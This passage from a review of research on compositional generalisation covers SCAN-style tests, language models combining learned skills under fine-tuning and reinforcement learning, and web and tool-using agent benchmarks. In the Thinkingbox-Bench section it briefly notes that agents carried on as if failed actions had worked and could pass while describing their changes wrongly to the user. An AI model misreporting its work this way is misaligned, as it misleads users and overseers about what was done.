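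The transformer failed when a command called for an unfamiliar pattern of movement. When it had to pull an object while spinning, the agent reached the right place in 88% of trials but got every action right in only 22%. Going south-west requires only the familiar actions of walking west and walking south. The recurrent network usually sent the agent all the way in one of these directions and then failed to turn, although its attention was on the correct square.

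The transformer also needed a lot of data to succeed. The world had 48 kinds of object, yet on most tests the transformer's accuracy fell sharply when Qiu and colleagues trained it on fewer than about 144,000 demonstrations, or 40% of the 360,000 available.

### Practice at learning new languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer but changed its training. Ordinary SCAN training uses one fixed language, so a network can rely on memorising what "walk twice" means. Lake and Baroni instead trained theirs on 100,000 practice rounds, each with its own randomly generated rules. In each round, four words stood for coloured circles and three words for functions that repeated or rearranged them.

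The network received a set of worked examples along with each query. The examples might show that "dax" is red, "dax fep" is red red red, and "wif" is green. The answer to "wif fep" is then green green green. Because "fep" could mean something different in the next round, the network could improve only by getting better at inferring rules from examples. Its weights stayed fixed during the final test.

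Twenty-five people took the same test without any such practice. They gave the rule-based answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the network. The rates are close partly by design, because the training answers included typical human mistakes at roughly the human rate. When the researchers instead took the most probable answer to each query, the best network got every query right.

Lake and Baroni applied a version of the procedure to SCAN, reshuffling the meanings of words during training. The error rate on "jump" commands fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%, but the error rate on the length split was 100%. They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but acknowledged that the method doesn't automatically extend to kinds of generalisation the network wasn't trained on.

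Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, objected that the result holds only under a very narrow definition of the learning problem. Goodale and Mascarenhas examined the network and found that it struggled with rules even slightly different from those in training. In training, a function could produce at most eight circles, so the possible rules included "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". They also found that the network made unsystematic errors on familiar kinds of problems and was sensitive to irrelevant details, such as the choice of arbitrary symbols.

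Their other objection is that Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for an explanation of systematic behaviour, and producing the behaviour does not explain it. A lookup table with four entries can handle a language of four sentences perfectly, but nothing about lookup tables explains why no entry is missing. This also affects forecasting, because if a tester doesn't know why an agent got three combinations right, those successes are weak evidence about the fourth.

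### Variety counts for more than quantity

The early networks may have failed because their training data had too little variety, rather than because there was too little of it. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) separated the two factors in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They built 120 versions of SCAN, all but one of nearly the same size, and added up to 90 invented verbs that combine with other words just as "walk" does. "Jump" still appeared only on its own in training. When these verbs were the only addition, small transformers got 3% of the "jump" combinations right with ten extra verbs and 93% with ninety.

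Moisio and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger evidence that there is a category whose members are interchangeable. A network has to infer such a category, which a programmer declares by writing an operator for "any object", and three other verbs provide little evidence for it. Small transformers can still fail the original "jump" split, which lacks the extra verbs. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that two-layer transformers did not find the compositional solution under any schedule tried for weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

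The same pattern held for grammatical structures. In COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, but the network must later interpret them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Accuracy began at 2%, and adding 60% more sentences of the existing kinds made no difference. Adding other kinds of noun phrase, such as those with adjectives, relative clauses or plurals, raised it to 69%. New verb tenses, which add no variety to noun phrases, had little effect. Adding two invented types of noun phrase then raised accuracy to 92%.

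Adding variety can reduce accuracy when the amount of data is fixed. In the version of SCAN with ninety extra verbs, also adding ninety new phrase structures reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, because the network saw fewer examples of each item.

Variety also matters in experiments with images. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that accuracy dropped by 27–95% on unseen combinations of visual properties, and that adding more images of the same combinations was not enough to prevent the drop. For image generators, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images.

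However, training doesn't have to include every combination. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) trained a robot on 16 tasks from a family of 64, chosen to cover the relevant pairs of subtasks. The robot succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the remaining tasks, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. A small share of the tasks can cover the pairs. For example, if a task consists of three choices with four options each, 16 well-chosen tasks out of 64 include every pair of options. The robot did poorly after training on small sets that included every option but too few of the pairs.

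### Combinations with new results

High accuracy on unseen combinations can also be misleading. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six-letter strings. One function sorts the letters, and another returns the most frequent letter. The order of these two doesn't matter, because sorting leaves the letter counts unchanged and a single letter is already sorted. A network that has learned "sort, then find the most frequent letter" can therefore get the reverse order right without combining anything.

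To rule this out, Pruthi and colleagues used six functions that each replace letters according to a random table, so that different sequences give different results. The networks were trained on about 80% of the possible sequences and tested on the rest. Those that wrote only the final string scored 0% at every length from two functions to six. For pairs, they had trained on about 29 of the 36 and could do none of the other seven. With the ordinary string functions, accuracy rose from near zero to between 70% and 80% as more of the test sequences had an equivalent in training.

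Networks that also wrote down the string after each function were nearly perfect on new sequences of the trained length. Like these networks, an action model works one state at a time. Networks that skipped the intermediate strings had to learn each sequence as a separate function.

Writing down the steps did not make the networks fully rule-like. In an action model, an operator does the same thing whether it comes first or fifth. The step-by-step networks became less accurate when functions appeared in positions where they had been rare in training, and when sequences were much longer or shorter than those in training. But these networks were small, and most had learned a single artificial task from scratch, so their failures are weak evidence about large pretrained models, which are trained on far more material.

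### Actions without preconditions

In SCAN, any action can follow any other, so the first jump in "jump twice" never makes the second impossible. Pruthi and colleagues' functions likewise accept any string. In the terms of the feasibility theorem, every initiation set contains every possible state, so each image always lies inside the next initiation set.

The agent in gSCAN faces walls and obstacles, but the network outputs the whole action sequence after seeing only the starting grid. It never has to continue from a state produced by its own imperfect actions.

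These tests measure whether a rule carries over to new arguments, as an operator with variables does. Success is a reason to expect that an agent that understands "put the cup in the drawer" will also understand the same request about a plate, but not that it will have pulled the drawer out far enough for the plate to fit.

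## Combining known skills inside a language model

Suppose a language model can delete the vowels from a word and can also reverse a word. Under an action model, it can therefore also delete the vowels and then reverse what is left. If f is deleting the vowels and g is reversing, the question is whether a language model that can compute f(x) and g(x) can also compute g(f(x)). The SCAN networks had to learn the individual skills and the rules for combining them from the same data. A language model often has the skills already, so experimenters can measure each one before they test the combination.

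A model may score poorly on a combined task only because it is weak at the individual skills. If it gets f right 90% of the time and g right 90% of the time, the product rule gives an expected score of 81% on the combined task. A score of 25% would then mean that something goes wrong in the combining, but a score of 80% would not. Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, use a measure that doesn't depend on the product rule. They prompt the same model twice, first for the result of f alone and then to apply g to that result. The gap between this score and the model's score on a single prompt for the whole task measures how much it loses by having to organise the two steps itself.

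The result also depends on whether the model has to answer at once or may write out the intermediate result.

### Answering at once

Answering the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires knowing that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. A model that must answer immediately has to find the age and use it to identify the element within a single internal calculation.

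*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this with invented facts, so that no model could have memorised the combined answer. After fine-tuning (further training) on these facts, models including GPT-4o failed to combine two of them without writing out their reasoning, although they could combine an invented fact with a real one. When they could write out their reasoning, they combined two invented facts with high accuracy, so they had learned the individual facts.

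More recent models do better, at least with real facts. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, an early 2026 post that also gives the Tesla example, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions without writing anything first. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and its successor Opus 4.5 did worse. Large models can therefore combine facts this way, but they are much less accurate with three facts than with two, and newer releases don't always do better.

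### Writing the intermediate result down

Suppose a model is given the list [1, 2, 3] and has to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from 0. If it writes down the list after each operation, it gets [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Each line fully describes the current state, so the model can apply the next operation without using any earlier line. A STRIPS planner works through a plan in nearly the same way. Without the written lines, the model has to compute one large function from the first list to the last, the kind of task on which Pruthi and colleagues' small networks failed.

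*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as graphs. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second uses the first's result. A written solution lists each node after the nodes it depends on. The solution even meets the frame assumption, because earlier lines don't change when the model adds new ones. However, the model takes the whole request and all its earlier lines as input, and any of that text can lead it to make a mistake.

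Ontalvilla and colleagues found that letting a model write out its reasoning is not enough to ensure that it combines its skills well. They gave seven open models tasks that combine one visual skill with one textual skill, such as reading a question from a picture and then answering it. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The weakest model, LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B, still averaged 19% on the picture questions from a single prompt, compared with 41% when the researchers split the work into two calls. In a card game that required adding up card values under certain conditions, Llama 3.2 11B scored 11% from one prompt and 44% from two calls. Prompts that spelled out which skill to use first closed much of the gap for the two LLaVA models but did little for Llama.

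The gap was much smaller in the strongest model. On the picture questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost only 0.39 points when it worked from a single prompt. Ontalvilla and colleagues point out that its developers had trained it on forms, receipts and tables, so it may have practised this combination. But on the card games, which it is less likely to have practised, it lost only 0.7 points, compared with 8.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The large gaps in older and smaller models are therefore not evidence of limits in today's best ones.

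One of the tasks, counting objects in photographs, can also be used to check the product rule. The first skill is finding and listing the objects, and the second is counting the entries in a list. The product column below shows the two measured accuracies multiplied together.

| Model | Finding objects | Counting a list | Product | Two calls | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 46.8% | 38.1% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
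| Molmo-72B | 65.9% | 79.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.7% | 99.5% | 67.3% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.8% | 99.9% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.2% |

The product is within three points of the two-call score for every model. It is sometimes far from the single-prompt score, most of all for Molmo-7B, whose single-prompt score for counting objects is three times the product. Ontalvilla and colleagues suspect that Molmo's training included counting objects directly, so it would not need to combine the two skills. An action model built from the two skills would describe the two-call procedure well, but not how Molmo-7B responds to a single prompt.

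### Skills shown only in the prompt

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) sets a harder test, in which the model has to learn both skills from examples in the prompt. In one of its nine tasks, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap them". So `* Dry Lie` becomes `Wet Stand`, `Sad Less #` becomes `Less Sad`, and `* Rich Humble #` should become `Proud Poor`. The models can already give the opposites of many words, but only the examples show what the symbols mean. Each prompt contained 2 to 30 examples of each single skill and up to 10 of the combination, in random order.

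Across twelve open models, adding examples of the combined task to the prompt improved accuracy, but adding examples of the single skills usually reduced it. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. The most common mistake was to carry out only one of the two operations, and models did this more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation.

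Liu and colleagues conclude that the models don't recognise the query as a combination, and so treat the single-skill examples as competing examples of how to answer the whole query. Two further results support this. When the researchers changed the symbols in the combined examples and the query so that they no longer matched those in the single-skill examples, adding more single-skill examples made almost no difference. In the middle layers of one model, Mistral-7B, the activity for a combined query was about as similar to the activity for a single-skill query as to that for another combined query.

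Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples didn't reliably help. Given `* Grow Respect #`, a model correctly wrote `Shrink Disrespect #`, which left only the swap to do. It then chose the wrong operator for that state and wrote `Respect Grow`, the result of applying both operations to `Shrink Disrespect`.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues numbered the steps in every example and put question marks where a single-skill example had no entry, to show the model where in the sequence each skill belongs. With 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination, accuracy averaged over the twelve models was 64% with plain examples, 67% with the intermediate step shown and 73% with numbered steps. They also prove that a learner that ignores this structure may need a number of examples proportional to the number of steps, whereas one that knows which step each example belongs to needs a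 number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Showing the intermediate step lowered accuracy for five of the twelve models, but raised it from 77% to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 71% to 86% for the larger of two DeepSeek models. Numbering the steps did not improve Llama 3.3's accuracy further. Llama 3.3 and the larger DeepSeek model were among the newest and largest in the study, which did not include the most powerful models available at the time, such as GPT-5.

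### Strategies that have to merge

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the single skills more thoroughly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of mathematical skills, always separately, and then tested it on problems that needed both. After training, the model often scored above 69% on the single skills, but it usually gained only about six points or less on the combined problems. It gained nothing on problems that combined finding greatest common divisors with finding the roots of polynomials.

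A combined problem for that pair asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factorises into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. But the model had practised common divisors only with whole numbers. To solve the problem, it has to realise that it can treat factors of a polynomial like factors of a number, and neither skill includes that idea. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose such problems and excluded any that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. OMEGA therefore tests something more demanding than an action model assumes, and its results provide little evidence about skills applied in sequence. In some pairs, the individual skills were also weaker. Accuracy on one of them, matching letter patterns, rose only from 6% to 22%.

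*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a similar model did learn to combine coding skills it could barely combine before. It attributes the difference from OMEGA to how the tasks are structured, since a programmer can join two simulation modules without inventing a new line of reasoning.

### Training on pairs of functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that models can learn to combine skills. The team wrote 25 functions that change a string, such as sorting its letters or removing repeats, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on single functions until it could apply each one given only its name. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final strings, to train one copy of the model on single functions and another on pairs. The tests used functions that had not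 appeared in either copy's reinforcement learning.

| Functions in sequence | Forecast from 90% per function | After practice on single functions | After practice on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | under 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 73% | near 0% | about 30% |
| 4 | 66% | near 0% | 15% |

The copy that practised single functions was about 90% accurate on them, but it almost always failed on three in a row, far more often than the product rule would predict. The copy that practised pairs improved on sequences longer than any it had practised, although each additional function still cut its accuracy by about half.

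Yuan and colleagues also sorted the models' wrong answers on three-function problems. Before practice on pairs of functions, more than half of all responses ignored the combination, for example by working out one function and stopping, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After this practice, the model never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong. An action model with probabilities could represent that kind of mistake.

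The type of training also mattered. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs led to only 15% accuracy on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on sequences of three. He and colleagues likewise found that a model fine-tuned on worked solutions did well on problems of familiar size but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning worked better.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA found so little improvement because its training never rewarded combining skills. Results from He and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained models on operations on data structures, such as inserting items into a list or a search tree. Practice on single operations improved performance on single operations but did little for sequences, while practice on sequences improved both. Part of their explanation also applies to the kitchen robot. A model that practises single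 insertions always starts from a list prepared for it, but in a sequence it has to continue from lists it has produced itself. It also has to switch between skills, and practice on single operations barely helped with sequences that alternated between inserting and deleting.

### What reinforcement learning needs to get started

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a combination of skills only if the model sometimes gets it right. Yuan and colleagues had the model try each problem 16 times and discarded the problems it never solved. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the model will solve 56% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, but with a chance of 1 in 10,000 it will solve only 0.16%.

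*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tests whether three small language models can combine two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Doing F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. The models learned to do each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 new problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

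Reinforcement learning then left two of the three models at zero. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48% because, according to its training logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before reinforcement learning. When Qu first fine-tuned the models on 100 worked combinations, reinforcement learning brought all three to 31–98%. With 300, they reached 87–99%.

Other experiments fit this pattern. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but achieved nothing if the earlier fine-tuning had contained no combinations. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models that first trained on composed examples later reached about 50% and 61% on two sets of four-function string problems, while reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% with twice the training budget. *Select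 and Improve* notes that its result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had seen no combinations before reinforcement learning. The results probably differ because that model could already solve many pairs if it had enough attempts.

This leaves open whether reinforcement learning creates new combinations or only makes rare successes common. Researchers test this by comparing models before and after training, with many attempts allowed per problem. If the original model catches up, it already had the ability. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also reports a lead that remained at 512 attempts, but only for a model that had learned the single skills well beforehand. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*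 reports that a model trained to rewrite strings of symbols solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

Ma and Anand (2026) disagree in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. In their experiments with short programs, the ability to combine skills came entirely from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning preserved it without extending it to longer combinations. Fine-tuning's effect depended on whether the examples had shortcuts. A handful of examples without shortcuts was enough, while more than ten times as many with shortcuts had no effect.

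### Longer chains and other tasks

The gains often carry over to longer chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs were more accurate on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems, at 69% versus 40% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 78% versus 58% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses Yuan and colleagues' string functions, also found that reinforcement learning improved performance on unseen combinations of various lengths.

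Some structures remain harder than others, even when they use the same operations. The models trained by He and colleagues did worst when they had to build several branches and then merge the results, because the next step then needs a result from much earlier than the previous line. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers and new forms of expression, but remained weak on expressions nested to the right, such as 50 − (6 × (3 + 4)).

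Yuan and colleagues also used Countdown to test whether the ability to combine string functions transfers to another task. They took a model that knew the basics of both Countdown and the string functions, and gave it reinforcement learning on strings alone. Its accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% when the training included pairs of functions, but only to 20% when it used single functions. The model still solved only 6% of four-number puzzles. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no training in Countdown failed completely. This suggests that models can learn a general ability to combine skills, but that it helps only on tasks whose basic skills they already have.

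Outside artificial tasks, the evidence is less direct. For *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) recorded which skills tend to occur together in real instructions and grouped them into a tree. They then had a language model write 4,000 training examples that combine skills from different branches. Training on these examples raised the base version of Llama-3-8B from −26 to 23 on WildBench, a test of complex requests on which GPT-4o scores 59. Training on examples that combined skills at random raised it to 20. The version that already had instruction training improved only from 34 to 36 with the tree-based examples. Wei and colleagues scored whole answers without measuring the separate skills, so some of the improvement may come from better individual skills rather than from combining them better.

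### A skill that works only in combination

Qu also trained models on F alone and then on 300 mixed sequences, so that they saw G only together with F. These models solved a few of the new combined problems, but when tested on G by itself, they were right at most 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised their success rate on the combined problems to between 17% and 40%. A tester who had started by testing each skill separately would have concluded that the models couldn't do G and left it out of the action model.

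## Web and tool-using agents on tasks built from familiar parts

A web agent reads a page, clicks and types, and the page may change in response, whereas a model that sorts letters or reverses words works only within its own text. Many web tasks divide into parts, such as logging in, ticking boxes or choosing a date, so researchers can test an agent on each part alone and then on several together.

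### CompWoB: easy tasks joined by "and then"

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test, built from MiniWoB, a collection of about a hundred miniature web tasks. The benchmark, CompWoB, has 50 tasks, each of which joins two to eight MiniWoB tasks with "and then", though most have only two or three parts. The parts came mainly from tasks that existing agents completed at least 80% of the time. The agents had training or worked examples for single tasks but none for the combinations.

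Some agents were general models, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, guided by elaborate prompts. The others were small models that the researchers had fine-tuned on demonstrations of single tasks. Both kinds are now obsolete, but later tests build on these results.

| Agent | Single tasks | Combined tasks | Combined tasks, instructions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, average of three prompting methods | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
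| GPT-4 with the best of these methods | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuned small models, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

At 94% per part, the product rule predicts 88% for two parts and 61% for eight, far above GPT-3.5's 24.9%. But this comparison is unfair to the prompted agents. They scored 94% with examples written for each single task, whereas their prompts for the combined tasks had examples for at most the first two parts, and sometimes for one or none. The fine-tuned models are a better test because they had trained on single tasks and kept what they learned. For them the rule predicts 73% for two parts and 62% for three. Their actual average was 54.8%, which is lower, but not dramatically so.

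Multiplying the success rates of a task's parts worked better for ranking the combined tasks than for predicting agents' success rates on them. Furuta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between this product and the agents' average success on the whole task, so the product accounts for about half of the variation. Agents also did worse when the instructions were long or the page's code was deeply nested.

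In one failure, the agent was told to click button ONE, then button TWO, then select three named options and submit. It skipped button ONE, tried to type into button TWO instead of clicking it, and selected an extra option. Skipped steps were common with all the prompting methods.

The last column of the table shows the effect of changing only the wording of the instructions. "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button" calls for the same actions in the same order as an instruction that mentions the button first. An action model doesn't represent wording, so it predicts the same success rate for both. But success rates fell by 24 percentage points for the fine-tuned models and 7 for the GPT-3.5 agents. Like the robot that never moved on to closing the tea box, the agents had trouble turning the request into a plan.

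CompWoB has few real preconditions. Some of its tasks require the agent to log in before writing an email, but the page lets it write the email without logging in, and only the grading program counts this as a failure. A mistake in one part therefore rarely prevents the agent from carrying out the next.

### From three components to eight

CompWoB has too few long tasks to show how success changes with the number of components. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that builds pages with any number of components from a set of ten MiniWoB tasks. Their benchmark, CompWoB+, has 100 tasks for each number of components from three to eight, with ten random variants of each of ten combinations.

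The study tested two small models and did not report success rates on single components, so applying the product rule requires estimating those rates from three-component tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 85% of these tasks. If the components fail independently and at equal rates, each one succeeds 0.85^(1/3) = 94.7% of the time, and eight in a row all succeed 0.947⁸ = 65% of the time.

| Model | Three components | Forecast for eight | Measured at eight | Eight, with the test-time method |
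|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 65% | 19% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 92% | 46% | 88% |

Both models did far worse than forecast. At eight components, Qwen3-8B performed as if each component succeeded only 81% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini as if each succeeded 91% of the time rather than 99%. Each component became less reliable as the number of components in the task increased.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A measured rate of 85% on 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate as low as about 77%, but even a 77% rate would give a forecast of 50% for eight components. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the ten variants of each combination resemble one another.

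Differences in difficulty among the base tasks could also make the forecast too high. Suppose one of the ten base tasks succeeds half the time and the other nine always succeed. A random set of three contains the hard task 30% of the time, so average success is 85%, which matches the measured rate. A random set of eight contains it 80% of the time, so average success is 60%. That is five points below the simple forecast, but still three times the measured 19%.

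The failures must come from how the agent handles a longer page and a longer request, because one component cannot leave the page in a bad state for the next. The pages are static, their submit buttons do nothing, and the agent writes its whole list of actions after seeing the page once. Since the components hardly affect one another, an action model of the page would correctly predict the result of every combination.

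### Solving the parts before the whole

The test-time method in the last column has the model practice the separate parts of a task before it attempts the whole. It does not change the model's weights.

1. The model splits the instruction into sub-goals, using a list of the ten base tasks as a guide.
2. For each sub-goal, it copies the relevant part of the page into a small page of its own.
3. It proposes actions for the small page, and a program carries them out in a simulated browser.
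4. The model judges whether they worked, with the help of checks that it has written in code. It gets up to three attempts.
5. The successful attempts go into the prompt as examples, and the model writes one list of actions for the original page.

With this method, success at eight components rose to 61% and 88%. Both figures are within four points of the forecasts, but this does not confirm the product rule, because the forecasts come from runs without the method. The gains indicate that the models had most of the skills they needed, since they could solve the components separately and then use the solutions on the full page.

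It is less certain that splitting the page caused the improvement. The method also supplies the names of the base tasks, a simulated browser, extra attempts and more computation, and the tests on CompWoB+ do not separate their effects. Li, Liu and colleagues found better evidence by testing a second version of the method on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites that include a shop and a code-hosting service. This version trains the model on its own attempts at the parts, which the model also grades. It raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 12.1% to 21.0%. When the researchers did not split goals, the rate was only 12.4%, and when they did not split pages, it was 15.0%.

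Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini are weak by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5.5 scores 67.3% on a version of WebArena with similar difficulty. The larger Qwen3-14B did better than Qwen3-8B on CompWoB+ but still declined by about 25% between seven components and eight. Li, Liu and colleagues tested no frontier model on CompWoB+, so their results don't show whether the strongest agents still lose more than the product rule predicts, or at what task size they would begin to. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, concludes that competence at sub-skills does not reliably lead to success on whole tasks, but much of its evidence also comes from older models.

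### When an extra change counts as failure

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) does test frontier models, using office work with lasting effects. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, consults a policy manual, and uses tools that read and change databases. The simulated person often leaves out details, so the agent has to ask for them or look them up.

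After each attempt, a program compares the databases with the correct final state. The agent may reach that state by any route, but the attempt fails if a change is missing or wrong, or if there is an extra one, such as a duplicate support ticket or an edit to another customer's record. Checking for extra changes in effect tests the frame assumption for the whole task.

Each model attempted every task 20 times.

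| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 averaged a 66.5% success rate, with its failures concentrated in particular tasks. It completed nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row and averaged 36% on the rest. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete only about one task in 3,500 20 times in a row. Qwen3.8-27B was unreliable on a much wider range of tasks. It completed 89% of them at least once, but only 11% every time.

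This is the same problem as with the easy and hard kitchens. An action model that gave Claude Opus 5 a 66.5% chance of processing each request would underestimate its chances on some requests and overestimate them on others. To improve the forecast, someone would have to find out what distinguishes the requests the agent handles reliably and add that to the preconditions.

The number of actions a task requires is a poor guide to its difficulty. Retail tasks require an average of 4.4 actions and insurance tasks 4.7, yet the 14 models without extra training on the benchmark averaged 59% on retail and 33% on insurance. They averaged 40% on booking tasks, which require 8.8 actions on average. If every action carried about the same risk of failure, booking would be the hardest of the three, and retail and insurance would be about equally hard.

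Li, Ko and colleagues also sorted the failures by their most visible symptom. In 80% of failures, averaged across models, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a search that found nothing. Some agents carried on as if a failed action had worked. Fikes and Nilsson added Shakey's monitor to prevent this.

In another 10% of failures, the main symptom was a change that went through but left the databases in the wrong state. This was the main symptom in 2% of Claude Opus 5's failures, compared with 28% for the older o3-pro. These labels describe what is visible in the transcripts and do not establish causes. Each failure has only one label, even though an agent may, for example, have both mishandled a tool error and made an unwanted change.

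For 477 of the 507 tasks, the grading program ignores what the agent tells the user, so an agent can pass after making the right changes but describing them wrongly. The researchers also did not measure the steps separately, so their results cannot be used to test the product rule. The results show that frontier agents still fail often on multi-step work, but not how much of the failure comes from weak steps and how much from combining them.

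### Training on recombined services

Developers can also train agents on combinations directly. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, had coding agents build 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, with a total of 10,130 tools. Each service keeps its own records. When an agent uses a tool, only the records of that service change:

new state of service *i* = result of the tool; new state of every other service = old state

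The frame assumption therefore holds between services by construction. Information moves from one service to another only if the agent reads it in the first and uses it in the second. For example, an agent might look up overdue tickets in a database, find the required response in a manual and then email the right customers.

To create a task, a program picks five services and draws a random path through them, with 7 to 12 visits in total. Each step leads to a service that requires information available only from the previous one. The path must return to at least one service because something in between has made its earlier information out of date. A coding agent turns the path into a realistic request, solves it to confirm that a solution exists, and writes checks on the final state. Each task also includes five irrelevant services as distractions.

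Choosing 5 services from 448 gives about 147 billion possible sets. The team trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 3,000 successful runs and then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks, so training covered only a tiny fraction of these sets. The model improved on all eight outside benchmarks, by an average of 9.2 points. The largest gain was on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that span several applications. Its success rate rose from 10.3% to 32.3%, above GPT-5.4's 27.7%. Most of the improvement came from training on the successful runs, and reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points on average.

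A separate comparison shows that combining services in the training runs mattered. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 1,000 runs that each used a single service, and another on 1,000 runs that each combined several.

| Benchmark | Before training | Single services | Combined services |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 10.3% | 12.8% | 33.3% |
| τ³-Banking (customer support at a bank) | 10.7% | 9.6% | 17.5% |

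Practice on single services barely helped on AutomationBench and slightly hurt performance on τ³-Banking. Yuan and colleagues found much the same with string functions. However, the comparison between the two copies of the model is not perfectly controlled. Both trained on the same number of runs, but tasks that combine services are more complex, so the copy trained on them may also have learned more about long tasks in general.

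These gains are also only indirect evidence about unseen combinations. The outside benchmarks use different services and tasks, so the gains could come from handling unfamiliar tools better, from combining skills better, or both. A stricter test would train on some combinations of the 448 services and compare success on those with success on the combinations left out.

Complete success also remains much rarer than partial success. On AutomationBench, the trained model averaged 73% with partial credit but finished only 32% of the tasks. An agent that updates the right record but never sends the required notification earns most of the credit without fulfilling the user's request.

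### Written skills that get in each other's way

Many agents now also load skills from written files. Each file contains instructions for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets, often with scripts and templates. Different people write these files, and an agent may load several for one task. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the instructions interact.

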